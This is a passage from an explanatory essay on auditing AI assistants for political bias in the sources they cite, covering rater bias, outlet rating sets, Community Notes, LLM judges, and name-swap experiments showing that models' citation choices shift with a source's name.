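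The robust outcome test still gives the right answer here, because it uses only the quality of the cited pages, which the raters scored correctly. B has a lower citation rate (20% against 80%) and higher accuracy (95% against 90%). But the auditor might wrongly dismiss this result, because in the biased ratings B's share of the pages falls from 80% at the lowest level to zero at the middle one, then rises to 25%.

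Overly generous ratings cause the opposite error. Suppose the assistant applies a bar of 0.70 to both sides, but the raters score B's 300 middling pages as 0.95 and its 500 poor pages as 0.75.

| Rated quality | Cited from A | Cited from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 of 600 | 500 of 500 |
| 0.75 | 200 of 200 | 0 of 500 |
| 0.55 | 0 of 200 | no pages |

The fair assistant now appears to reject 500 pages from B that it would have accepted from A. The robust outcome test also wrongly indicates a higher bar for B, because B has a lower citation rate than A (50% against 80%) and, by these ratings, its cited pages are more accurate (95% against 90%).

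In general, suppose raters score side *s*'s pages near the bar too high by an amount *b<sub>s</sub>*, which is negative if they score them too low. The auditor then measures a bar of *t<sub>s</sub>* + *b<sub>s</sub>* for that side, and:

measured gap between the bars = (*t*<sub>B</sub> − *t*<sub>A</sub>) + (*b*<sub>B</sub> − *b*<sub>A</sub>)

Raters who are equally harsh on both sides don't distort the comparison. The auditor needs a measure whose bias is nearly the same for both sides, so that *b*<sub>B</sub> − *b*<sub>A</sub> is close to zero. Collecting more pages won't reduce this difference.

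### Ratings of whole outlets

Most of the citation audits described so far use quality scores from organisations that rate entire websites. NewsGuard's journalists give each news site up to 100 points on nine weighted criteria. According to *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search*, the criteria include whether the site publishes false content, corrects its errors and separates news from opinion. Researchers usually treat a score below 60 as unreliable. Media Bias/Fact Check rates a site's factual reporting on a 10-point scale and its political bias separately.

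Political bias could enter when raters decide which stories are false, or which of those are serious. It could also enter through the criteria. A site that mixes news with opinion loses points even if its facts are right, so if one side's outlets do this more often, their scores will understate their accuracy.

One way to look for bias is to see whether different raters agree. Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, compared six sets of ratings. Besides NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check, they used:

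- Ad Fontes Media, a company that has at least three analysts rate each article, with left, right and centre views represented;
- trust ratings of 60 sites by eight professional fact-checkers;
- a set of scores that researchers had compiled from various lists of problematic sites;
- the Iffy index, a list of unreliable sites.

The correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Lin and colleagues then built a combined score for 11,520 sites. Since no organisation had rated them all, they used a program to predict the missing ratings from the existing ones, then reduced the results to a single weighted score that captured 68% of the variation. They left NewsGuard's ratings out of the published version because the company doesn't allow others to publish scores that include them.

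| Outlet | NewsGuard | Media Bias/Fact Check | Ad Fontes | Fact-checkers | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Fox News | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Breitbart | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Common Dreams | not published | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| Raw Story | not published | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.46 |

The raters' agreement is real but less reassuring for an audit of political sources than the correlations suggest. The correlations cover sources ranging from Reuters, at the top of the combined score, to the health site Natural News, at the bottom. Raters can agree about such extremes and still disagree about the middle, where a quality bar is likely to fall. The fact-checkers gave the progressive site Common Dreams almost the lowest possible score, while Media Bias/Fact Check gave it 0.75.

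Many partisan outlets have middling combined scores. Yang's audit counted outlets above 0.5 on a similar scale as high-quality. If the same cut-off were applied to the combined score, a change of 0.05 would reclassify Fox News (0.53), Common Dreams (0.54), Raw Story (0.46) or the conservative Daily Caller (0.47).

The sets are also not fully independent. The Iffy index consists of sites that Media Bias/Fact Check rated as having low credibility, so those two were bound to agree to some extent. Some of the ratings in the combined score measure how politically unbiased an outlet is, so an outlet can lose points for its slant as well as its errors, which is awkward in an audit meant to separate the two.

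Lin and colleagues acknowledge that combining ratings reduces a bias found in only one list, but not one they all share. If most professional raters lean the same way, comparing their ratings won't reveal the lean.

### Panels balanced by party

An auditor who distrusts professionals can ask ordinary people to rate outlets, with equal numbers from each party. The average rating is unbiased only if the two parties' biases cancel. Suppose Democrats rate right-leaning outlets 0.30 too low, Republicans rate left-leaning outlets 0.10 too low, and each group judges its own side's outlets correctly. The average is then 0.15 too low for right-leaning outlets and 0.05 too low for left-leaning ones, which leaves a bias of 0.10 against right-leaning outlets. Raters may also distrust a careful outlet because they have never heard of it.

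Mosleh and colleagues used a balanced panel to study Twitter suspensions in *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (*Nature*, 2024). They identified 100,000 people who had used election hashtags on Twitter in October 2020 and sampled 9,000 of them, half of whom had shared #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. They recorded which news sites each person had linked to in the month before the election and checked nine months later whether the account still existed.

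Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the users with Trump hashtags and 4.5% of those with Biden hashtags, a ratio of 4.4. To find out whether the two groups behaved differently, the researchers used ratings of 60 news sites by the eight fact-checkers and by laypeople. According to Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?*, the lay panel had 970 members and was nationally representative. The panel gave fairly high marks to both the right-leaning New York Post and the New York Times. By its ratings, the median Trump-hashtag user had shared four times as many links to low-quality sites as the median Biden-hashtag user. Trump-hashtag users still shared far more such links by the Republican panelists' ratings alone.

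The researchers also simulated a neutral rule, in which every link to a low-quality site carries a 1% chance of suspension, whoever posts it. A user who shares *n* such links then has a chance of suspension of:

1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>

That is about 10% after 10 links and 33% after 40. Based on the balanced panel's ratings, the neutral rule would suspend 2.41 times as many Trump-hashtag users as Biden-hashtag users, and the fact-checkers' ratings led to equivalent findings. Techdirt's *Researchers Confirm*, a commentary strongly on the researchers' side, quotes these results.

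The simulation shows only that a neutral rule can produce a large gap. The difference between the simulated ratio of 2.41 and the real ratio of 4.4 can't be treated as Twitter's bias, because the simulated ratio depends on the 1% that the researchers chose. Twitter also had other reasons to suspend accounts, and the researchers estimated that the Trump-hashtag users were more likely to be bots.

Similar patterns appeared in seven other datasets from 2016 to 2023, which included people from 16 countries. Rand, one of the researchers, cautions that politically active Twitter users don't represent Americans in general and that the pattern may differ at other times.

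#### The critics' reply

Conservative critics object that "misinformation" is a vague and contested category that can serve as cover for suppressing opinions. Reason answers that the result holds with Republican raters. This is a good answer to the charge that liberal raters produced the result, because if Republicans are lenient towards right-leaning sites, their ratings should make the difference between the two groups look smaller than it is.

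But the Republicans rated only the sites they were given. Lin and colleagues describe what is evidently the same set of 60 sites, which earlier researchers had picked from lists by BuzzFeed News, the fact-checking site PolitiFact, academics and others. A Republican panel member could give Daily Kos a low score but couldn't add a left-leaning site that the lists had missed. If the lists missed many such sites, the study would undercount Biden supporters' links to low-quality sites. Rating whole sites also means counting every link to a site the same way, even if the article is accurate or the user posted it to mock it.

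Reason adds that the timing may matter, since Trump's supporters had an obvious motive in 2020 to share claims about a stolen election. The main point still holds, because a neutral rule would still have affected them more in that period.

The study can't show whether Twitter applied the same bar to both sides. As Reason points out, nobody outside the company knows exactly why it suspended these users. A direct test would compare how often Twitter suspended users from each side who had broken the same rules equally often. In an account of the study, Mosleh concedes that the analysis does not rule out bias, but also states that the asymmetry "should not be attributed to partisan bias", a claim the evidence does not support.

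#### Using each side's own raters

The Republican-only ratings suggest a method for source audits. An auditor could have supporters of each side rate all the pages, then calculate the gap between the quality bars separately from each group's ratings. If each group errs in favour of its own side, the true gap lies between the two results.

Suppose B's bar is really 0.15 higher than A's. A's supporters underrate B's pages by 0.10 relative to A's, so their ratings give a gap of 0.05. B's supporters overrate B's pages by 0.05, so their ratings give a gap of 0.20. Both gaps are positive, so partisan rating can't explain the finding that B faces a higher bar. If the bars were really equal, the gaps would be −0.10 and 0.05, and the auditor could not reach a verdict. The auditor doesn't have to decide which group is right, but strongly partisan raters would leave a range too wide to be useful.

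### Notes that need agreement across political lines

In Community Notes, users of X (formerly Twitter) write notes explaining why a post is misleading, and other users rate whether each note is helpful. The platform displays a note only if users who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful.

In *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) examined 218,382 English-language notes written between January 2023 and June 2024. They inferred each poster's party mainly from the accounts the person followed, and used a language model to resolve disagreements between their two methods.

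| | Republicans' posts | Democrats' posts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all proposed notes | 60.05% | 39.95% |
| Proposed notes that users rated helpful | 10.41% | 6.78% |
| Number of notes rated helpful | 13,658 | 5,911 |

Republicans' posts thus received 2.3 times as many helpful notes. This reflects both the number of notes users proposed, which was 1.5 times as high for Republicans' posts, and the likelihood that those notes would be rated helpful, which was also 1.5 times as high. When the researchers used only one of their two methods of inferring party, the ratio was 1.7 or 2.1, depending on the method. Among posts with helpful notes, Republicans wrote 82% of those about health and 64% of those about the economy.

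Renault and colleagues considered two innocent explanations for the imbalance. In a random sample of 474,394 posts, more came from Democrats, which counts against the explanation that Republicans post more. The other explanation is that Democrats are overrepresented among the people who write and rate notes. That could explain why users proposed more notes on Republicans' posts, but the requirement for agreement should then have reduced the imbalance among helpful notes, and it grew from 60% among proposed notes to 70% among helpful ones.

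This is good evidence against the idea that a few biased fact-checkers produced the earlier findings. Its main weakness is that partisan disagreement can prevent a helpful note from ever appearing, a risk Rand himself warns about in MIT Sloan's *Online content moderation*. If one side's falsehoods tend to be about more divisive subjects, fewer of them will receive a helpful note. The conservatives who volunteer to rate notes may also differ from other conservatives. And the researchers have no verdicts on posts that attracted no notes, which is the selective labels problem again.

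One study found that Community Notes about COVID-19 vaccines agreed with expert judgement about 97.5% of the time. This is evidence that the notes that appear are accurate, but auditors can't use it to determine how many falsehoods from each side went without a note.

The robust outcome test can also be applied to the notes. Proposing a note corresponds to a police search, and a helpful rating corresponds to finding contraband. The outcome test alone would suggest that note writers flagged Democrats' posts on weaker grounds, because a smaller share of those notes were rated helpful. But the writers also flagged Democrats' posts less often, so the robust test is inconclusive.

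This study and the one on suspensions both examined what people post. Neither measured how accurate the two sides' news pages are, so an auditor still has to measure the quality of the pages in the pool.

A source audit could borrow the method by asking people from both sides to judge the same claims and keeping only the claims on which they agree. The auditor should report how many claims this excludes from each side. The excluded claims may include many of those on which an assistant is most likely to treat the sides differently.

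### Checks of single claims

Directly checking a source's claims fits the invented example's definition of quality better than rating outlets or surveying trust does. It also avoids relying on citation counts, the imperfect measure used in the studies of journal editors.

Fact-checkers can introduce bias through the claims they choose as well as through their verdicts. Professional organisations can check only a small fraction of what people publish. One of Meta's main partners reviewed about 125 stories a month at the height of the company's programme, according to MIT Sloan. If fact-checkers choose the claims that look most suspicious to them, one side may have more false claims on record simply because they checked it more. An auditor can avoid this by drawing claims at random from the candidate pages.

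The verdicts are harder to make neutral. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects a share *f* of correct claims and wrongly accepts a share *g* of incorrect ones. For a page of quality *q*, the measured accuracy is:

*q*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *q*)*g*

Suppose A's page and B's page both have a quality of 0.75 and a *g* of 10%. If the checker rejects 5% of the correct claims on A's page and 15% on B's, the measured accuracy is 0.74 for A and 0.66 for B. This modest difference in strictness creates a gap of nearly eight points between two equally good pages, about the size of the seven-point accuracy gap in the base case.

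Auditors could estimate this bias by mixing in claims with known answers, such as figures from official statistics. Half of these claims would favor one side politically and half the other, with equal numbers of true and false claims in each half. If the checkers make the same mistakes about both sides' claims, their other verdicts become more credible. But many political claims are harder to settle than a statistic. PolitiFact uses six verdicts, including "half true" for statements that are partly accurate but leave out important details, and an auditor who needs a yes or no has to decide which verdicts count as true.

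Some audits combine accuracy with even more debatable criteria. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports an audit of four chatbots based on more than 3,100 questions. Of the answers about elections, 90% failed on accuracy, bias or source selection, but only about 36% contained a factual error. So more than half failed only because of judgements about bias or sources. An auditor should report such judgements separately, because a reader may accept the findings of factual error but dispute the others.

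The accuracy of an answer also doesn't measure the quality of its sources, because an assistant can cite a poor source and still correct it in the answer. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test run with NewsGuard in which chatbots passed on false narratives less often than search results did, but cited state-controlled and state-aligned media at largely similar rates.

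### Language models as judges

Checking claims on thousands of pages takes a lot of work, so auditors may want to use a language model. They could first remove the outlet's name, the author's name and the links from each page, so that the model can't judge the page by the outlet's reputation.

The model may have absorbed the views of the raters the auditor wanted to avoid. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had checked. They scored the models from 0 to 1, giving equal weight to each of PolitiFact's six verdicts. Standard models without web search scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Web search raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o by 0.50, but GPT-4o often cited PolitiFact's own article on the claim.

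Given summaries of relevant PolitiFact articles, GPT-4o scored as high as 0.90. But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so a model could score well by finding and repeating the right verdict, even if it couldn't have reached it independently. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones are probably better at checking claims, but a higher score on this test would still mean closer agreement with PolitiFact, including any political bias in its verdicts.

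The sources OpenAI's models cited tended to lean left and have high NewsGuard ratings, even excluding PolitiFact. DeVerna and colleagues note that this could come from the models, the search system or a real relationship between accuracy and political leaning. They can't separate these explanations with their data.

The researchers told each model who had made the claim, so their results don't show how well models judge anonymous text. Even with the names removed, a model may recognise an article from its training data or infer the outlet's politics from its vocabulary.

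If the model that judges the pages shares the assistant's bias, the audit can miss the double standard. The assistant in the earlier example has a bar of 0.70 but underrates B's pages by 0.10, so they need a true quality of 0.80 to pass. If the judge also underrates B's pages by 0.10, the auditor will measure a bar of 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70 for B, the same as for A. Using a model from another company reduces this risk only if the two companies' models don't share the bias, so the auditor should also test the judge on claims with known answers.

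### Where outlet averages break down

Outlet ratings remain popular because they take little work to use, but they assign the same quality to everything a site publishes. Lin and colleagues point out that a site's articles are rarely, if ever, all of the same quality. For example, low-rated sites often republish articles from agencies such as the Associated Press.

Suppose an outlet on side A publishes only pages of quality 0.75, while half the pages from an outlet on side B have quality 0.95 and the other half 0.55. Both outlets average 0.75. An assistant that applies the same bar of 0.70 to both sides cites all the pages from A's outlet and half of those from B's. An auditor who uses the averages will conclude that the assistant rejects half of B's pages while accepting equally good ones from A. The outcome test will also be wrong, because the auditor records the cited pages from B's outlet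 as 75% accurate when they are 95% accurate.

Ratings are least useful for new websites. In September 2026 NewsGuard published an audit of how seven chatbots answered election questions. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one partisan site made to look like local news. Only one answer identified such a site as partisan.

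NewsGuard has a commercial interest in this result. Its subscribers can see its scores next to the sources that ChatGPT and Gemini cite, and in June 2026 it launched a news chatbot, which NewsGuard (2026) advertises as doing the opposite of existing ones "in every respect". The count may still be right, but this interest is a reason for someone else to repeat it.

A month later, an NPR investigation found the same kind of problem. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reported that ChatGPT's answers drew on these fake local news sites, while Google's products avoided promoting them. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), ChatGPT cited the network of sites in 19 answers about competitive House races, roughly half of those NPR tested. One site, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories,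 all about the same Democratic candidate in Michigan. NPR could not find out who ran the sites.

Without data on the candidate pool, we can't tell from these counts whether ChatGPT applies a lower bar to Democratic sites. An audit that relies on existing ratings and drops unrated sites could miss these citations altogether, because a site created for one campaign may have no quality score and no social media history from which to infer its political side.

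Checking claims would allow the audit to include the pages again, but it might miss what is wrong with them. An article that correctly lists a candidate's policies could pass every check while concealing that it is campaign material. NewsGuard's criteria cover transparency as well as credibility, so they could penalize the concealment. An auditor who wants to count concealment should score it separately from accuracy and apply the same rule to both sides' sites.

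## What does it show if the choice changes with the source's name?

An auditor can avoid many disputes about quality by showing an assistant the same text under two outlets' names. The text is equally good both times, so if the assistant cites it more often under one name, the name must be the reason.

Economists use this design to study hiring. They answer job advertisements with invented applications and assign the applicants' names at random. In an experiment published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent about 5,000 such applications to employers in Boston and Chicago. Applications with names common among white Americans received about 50% more callbacks than those with names common among Black Americans.

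An employer might notice if the same application arrived twice, so these researchers compared averages over many applications. Police researchers can't run this experiment because nobody can repeat a traffic stop and change only the driver's race. Assistants are much easier to test because an auditor can replay the same search results thousands of times without earlier runs affecting later ones.

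A name-swap test has three steps:

1. Take a text and show it to the assistant under an outlet name from side A.
2. Show the same text, in the same position among the same other results, under a name from side B.
3. Repeat this with many texts and positions, and compare how often the assistant cites them.

The result is the name effect:

name effect = Pr(cited | text, name from A) − Pr(cited | text, name from B)

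Infra-marginality can't distort this comparison, because both names appear on the same texts. Suppose an assistant judges the 2,000 invented pages by their text alone and applies a bar of 0.70 to both sides. It would cite the same 1,300 pages whether all 2,000 carried A's name or B's. If its bar for B were 0.80 instead, it would cite 1,300 pages under A's name and 800 under B's.

### The same news from different outlets

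*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) reports such tests on 12 models from six companies, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and small models from Meta and Alibaba. The researchers used a language model to write 25 pairs of short news stories. The stories in each pair had the same meaning but different wording. The researchers labelled each story with an outlet's name and told each tested model to act as a news editor and choose the story with the higher journalistic standards.

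The names came from 20 left-leaning, 20 centrist and 20 right-leaning outlets. The researchers compared every pair of outlets equally often and controlled for the order of the stories. If names made no difference, each outlet would win about half of its comparisons. Instead, the outlets' winning percentages had a standard deviation of 18 points for GPT-4.1-mini, 21 points for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and only four points for one of the DeepSeek models. Larger models usually had stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences ranked the outlets in largely the same order.

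Khan and colleagues also asked the models directly which outlets had higher standards. The answers often didn't match the models' choices between stories, so asking a model to compare outlets can't replace a name-swap test.

A second experiment used real articles from AllSides, a website that collects left, centre and right coverage of the same events. For each of 3,855 events, the models chose one of three articles. Khan and colleagues ran six versions:

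- with the outlets' names hidden;
- with the names shown;
- with the names shown and an instruction to disregard preconceptions about outlets;
- with the names swapped between left and right, left and centre, or centre and right.

Real articles differ in style and quality, so a model could favor left-leaning articles for many reasons when the names are hidden. How its choices change when the names are shown or swapped is more informative. Most models chose left-leaning and centrist outlets more often once they saw the names. They also chose articles from right-leaning outlets more often when those articles carried a left-leaning or centrist outlet's name. Some of the smaller models chose the three groups about equally often, whatever the names.

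Telling the models to judge only whether an article was well rounded and supported its claims hardly changed their choices. In some cases they chose left-leaning and centrist outlets even more often.

Choosing an article to publish is not the same as citing one in an answer. Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, came closer to what an assistant does. They gave five models 1,340 questions about events in 2024, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning article, and had them write answers with citations. They measured the lean as:

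(left citations − right citations) / (left citations + right citations)

The result ranged from 5.0% for Qwen2.5-7B to 10.6% for Qwen2.5-14B, with GPT-4o at 9.2%. A value of 10.6% means 55% of the citations went to left-leaning articles, or about 124 for every 100 to right-leaning ones. Yang found a far higher ratio, nearly 50 to 1, for OpenAI's models in real use. But the models in this experiment always had one article from each side and could cite both, which pulls the measure towards zero.

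Dai and colleagues then removed the outlets' names and, in another version, swapped them between the two articles. They concluded that the lean came from the names, not the content. The models could identify an outlet's politics almost perfectly from its name but were poor at identifying an article's politics from the text alone. Instructions meant to remove the bias had failed in the AllSides experiment, and here they made it worse.

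Human raters found the two articles equally relevant to the question in 94% of the 50 cases they checked. Dai and colleagues therefore have good grounds for ruling out relevance as the explanation. But equally relevant articles can differ in accuracy, and the models may have used the names as evidence of which article was more likely to be right.

### Invented sources that contradict each other

A famous outlet's name carries associations with its politics, audience and track record. To separate the type of source from these associations, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, invented both the sources and the facts. They tested 13 open-weight models on 7,440 conflicts, each between two tables that disagreed about one detail, such as an invented person's date of birth. The sources were newspapers, government agencies, private individuals and social media accounts.

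For each conflict, the researchers measured how much the sources changed the model's answer:

source effect = Pr(first fact | sources named) − Pr(first fact | no sources named)

If a model gave the first fact a probability of 55% without sources and 75% with them, the source effect would be 20 points in favour of the first source.

All 13 models favoured a fact with a named source over one without. When both facts had sources, the models generally favoured government agencies most, then newspapers, then individuals and social media accounts. Eleven of the 13 ranked both agencies and newspapers above both individuals and social media accounts. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers.

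The models couldn't have learned anything about these particular sources in training, so they must have responded to the type of source each name suggested. An unknown website could benefit by calling itself a newspaper, which may be part of why sites posing as local news get cited.

Repetition could overturn the ranking, and it affected the models much more than the number of sources that agreed. When the table from a social media account appeared twice, the models switched from the government's version to that account's, although the second copy contained no new evidence. The repetition moved their answers by an average of 30 points. When two different accounts supported the same fact in a single table, the average shift was only six points and the models stayed with the government's version.

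Telling models to weigh credibility and ignore repetition reduced the problem but usually didn't restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues had more success with additional training, which cut the repetition effect by up to 79% in one small model. An auditor should include the same number of copies from each side, because if side A's outlets reprint one another's stories and side B's don't, the repetition could look like a preference for A's names.

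### Agents choosing from real search results

The largest of these experiments started from live searches. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, gave 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek v4 Flash, 4,822 requests: 1,500 for products, 786 for hotels and 2,536 for scholarly papers. For each request, the model wrote its own search query, received up to ten results, and selected any number of them as suitable. Each result included a title, a short extract and the web address, but the model couldn't open the page.

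#### Matching the results

An assistant may favour a source because its results are better, so Song and colleagues had to compare results of similar quality. They divided each request into requirements, such as a colour and a maximum price. Another language model judged which requirements each result met, without seeing which source the result came from. Its judgments agreed with those of human judges about as well as the human judges agreed with each other.

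The researchers compared two results from the same search only if they came from different sources and met exactly the same requirements. To remove the effect of position, they showed the model each list repeatedly, rotating it so that every result appeared once in each place. For each rotation, they recorded 1 if the model selected only the first result of the pair, −1 if only the second, and 0 if both or neither.

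A simple average of these numbers would flatter a source that mostly met weak rivals. Song and colleagues therefore fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which is similar to the rating systems used in chess. It gives each source a rating β that takes its opponents into account. They then converted the rating into a preference score:

score = (*e*<sup>β</sup> − 1) / (*e*<sup>β</sup> + 1 + ν*e*<sup>β/2</sup>)

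Here ν controls how common ties are, and an average source has a β of 0. If β is 1 and ν is 2, the score is 0.24, so the model would select that source's results 24 percentage points more often than an average source's.

All 12 models preferred some sources and avoided others in each of the three domains. For the four most common sources in each domain, 110 of the 144 combinations of model and source showed a statistically significant preference. The median score was +15 points for preferred sources and −18 for avoided ones.

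The models mostly agreed. All of them preferred Walmart, but only two preferred Target, a similar retailer. Ten preferred Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia. In searches for papers, the preprint site arXiv scored between +16 and +34, and the blogging platform Medium scored between −5 and −26.

#### When the worse result wins

Song and colleagues then compared pairs of results that met the same requirements, except that the better result met one more. They counted the cases in which the model selected exactly one of the two.

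| Source of the worse result | Source of the better result | How often the worse result won |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Dispreferred | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Dispreferred | Preferred | 2% |

These are medians across the models and domains. In the top row, individual figures ranged from 48% to 97%, so the effect wasn't limited to one or two unusual models. A dispreferred source generally hurt a result more than a preferred source helped it.

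This comparison doesn't yet isolate the effect of the name. The researchers had classified the sources using the same runs, so a source whose results appealed to the models for some other reason would have been more likely to count as preferred. The list of requirements also omits some good reasons for choosing a result. Facebook was strongly dispreferred in hotel searches, with scores from −19 to −52, but a traveller might reasonably want a booking page instead of a Facebook post.

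#### Hiding and swapping the names

Song and colleagues therefore showed 11 of the models the same results again with the web addresses and source names hidden. Restoring this information raised the scores of preferred sources by 5.8 points on average and lowered those of disfavored sources by 5.9. For most models, the web address alone produced nearly all the change.

Finally, they swapped the web addresses within pairs that met the same requirements. They showed the model each pair in both orders, with the original and the swapped addresses, and it had to select one result each time. The table gives the difference between how often the models selected a text under a preferred source's address and under a dispreferred one's.

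| Domain | Smallest difference among the 12 models | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 19 points | 65 points |
| Hotels | 3 points | 24 points |
| Scholarly papers | 9 points | 21 points |

The difference was positive for every model in every domain. Only three of the 36 differences could easily be due to chance, and all three were for hotels. The 65-point difference was for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which selected a product 82% of the time under the preferred address and 18% under the other.

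This is strong evidence that names affect choices, including in models released in 2026. But the study covers shopping, hotels and scholarly papers, not politics. The two studies of political outlets used older models, and none of the four studies tested Claude. An assistant that opens the full page may also depend less on the name than one that sees only a short extract.

### Three explanations for a name effect

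If the choice changes when only the source's name changes, the assistant is using the name. It may still hold both sides to the same bar, because a source's reputation can be evidence about things the text doesn't show. For example, a reader can't tell from an article whether the reporter called a second witness, but may know that one newspaper requires it and another doesn't.

The name effect could come from taste-based discrimination, where the bars differ, or from statistical discrimination, where the assistant applies one bar but uses the name to estimate accuracy. Economists divide statistical discrimination into two kinds:

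- **Accurate statistical discrimination.** A's pages really are more accurate by the amount that the assistant expects.
- **Inaccurate statistical discrimination.** The assistant overrates A's outlets or underrates B's.

Accurate statistical discrimination can produce a large name effect. Suppose pages from two outlets look equally good, but 90% of the claims on A's pages are correct, compared with 70% on B's. An assistant that knows this and requires at least an 80% chance that a claim is correct will cite every such page under A's name and none under B's. The name effect is then 100 percentage points, even though both outlets face the same bar. The assistant also rejects B's careful pages, because it can't tell them from the careless ones by their text.

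#### Signs that models use names as evidence

Several results suggest that the models treat names partly as information. In Khan and colleagues' tests, the models chose a paper labelled as from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when it was about health, but 19% when it was about computer vision. They seemed to use the journal's name as a sign of expertise in a particular field, which is sensible.

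The preferences Song and colleagues measured were also related to quality. Among the 20 most common sources in each domain, those whose results met more requirements on average tended to have higher preference scores, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.78.

In some cases, the models explained how they used the name. One model, choosing between two children's clothing listings without prices for a buyer with a $50 limit, selected Walmart's over eBay's because it expected Walmart to be cheaper. When the researchers added the same suitable price to both listings in pairs like this, all five models they tested became less likely to select the preferred source, by 3 to 28 percentage points. A preference for the name alone wouldn't depend on whether the price was missing. But Qwen3.5-27B still chose the preferred source 94% of the time, so the missing price accounts for little of its preference.

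This may also help explain why instructions to be unbiased fail, since they don't include the information that the outlets are equally reliable. In the shopping test, telling the models that the web address had nothing to do with the price made almost no difference, but telling them that the dispreferred retailer was usually cheap lowered the preferred source's share by 7 to 23 points. This suggests that changing the models' expectation works better than asking them to have none, although they may simply have followed the hint.

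#### Signs that the evidence is misused

Other results are hard to reconcile with accurate use of reputation. Some models in Khan and colleagues' tests responded differently to how old an outlet was depending on whether the label gave its founding year or its age in years. Both labels contain the same information, so at least one response must be wrong. GPT-4.1-nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80% of comparisons when the label gave the service's name, but in only 53% when it gave the service's account name on X.

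A training experiment by Song and colleagues shows how a model can learn to misuse a name. They trained three small models to choose the better of two products, using 5,000 pairs labelled with invented shops. The better product came from a target shop in 50%, 80% or 20% of the pairs. The models then chose between products that met the same requirements.

| How often the better product came from the target shop in training | How often the models then chose the target shop |
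|---|---|
| 50% | 49–51% |
| 80% | 70–75% |
| 20% | 25–29% |

In the training data with the 80% rate, the shop's name was a clue to the better product. But the descriptions already showed which requirements each product met. When two products met the same requirements, the name gave no further information about which was better, yet the models still used it to choose. They counted the same evidence twice, once from the description and again from the name.

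Training could also reduce an existing preference. Before training, the three models chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy or AliExpress in 54% to 63% of equal pairs. After training in which Amazon had the better product half the time, they chose it in 50% to 52%.

A political version of this process is plausible. If the articles that human raters preferred in training came mostly from A's outlets, a model could learn to favour those names even when B's article was equally good. Nobody has shown this happening with any assistant. Khan and colleagues tested a simpler explanation, that models favour outlets whose names often appear near the phrase "journalistic standards" in large collections of web text. That explanation failed because Fox News appeared with the phrase often but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared with it less often and ranked high.

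### How large a name effect can accuracy justify?

An auditor can check whether a name effect is justified by comparing its size with the real difference in accuracy between the outlets. The two must first be put in the same units, because a name effect is a difference in citation rates and depends on how close the text is to the bar. In the example with accuracies of 90% and 70%, the name effect would fall from 100 points to zero if the bar were 0.60, because the assistant would then cite both pages.

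The solution is to vary the quality of the text as well as the name, and measure how much better a text from B must be to get the same treatment. Let *x* be the accuracy a reader would expect from the text alone. The figures below are invented.

| Expected accuracy from the text, *x* | Cited under A's name | Cited under B's name |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 20% | 5% |
| 0.70 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.80 | 80% | 50% |
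| 0.90 | 95% | 80% |

The name effect is 15 points in the top and bottom rows and 30 in the middle two, but B's text must always be 0.10 better to match A's citation rate. An auditor can compare this horizontal distance, the name gap, with a difference in accuracy.

Suppose the assistant adjusts its estimate by *r<sub>s</sub>* when it sees a name from side *s*. It cites the page if *x* + *r<sub>s</sub>* is at least *t<sub>s</sub>*, so the text has to reach *t<sub>s</sub>* − *r<sub>s</sub>*. The name gap is therefore:

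name gap = (*t*<sub>B</sub> − *t*<sub>A</sub>) + (*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)

Now let *d* be the real difference in accuracy between A's and B's pages whose texts look equally good. Subtracting it leaves the part that accuracy can't justify:

name gap − *d* = (*t*<sub>B</sub> − *t*<sub>A</sub>) + (*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub> − *d*)

The first bracket on the right is the difference between the bars (taste-based discrimination). The second is the assistant's error about the outlets (inaccurate statistical discrimination). With accurate statistical discrimination, both are zero, so the name gap equals *d*.

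If A's pages in the example are actually more accurate by 0.10, reputation justifies the whole name gap. If they are more accurate by 0.04, the assistant requires 0.06 too much from B. As before, the auditor can't tell whether the assistant sets a higher bar for B or underrates B's outlets. A result of zero isn't conclusive either, since an assistant could underrate B's outlets and offset that with a lower bar.

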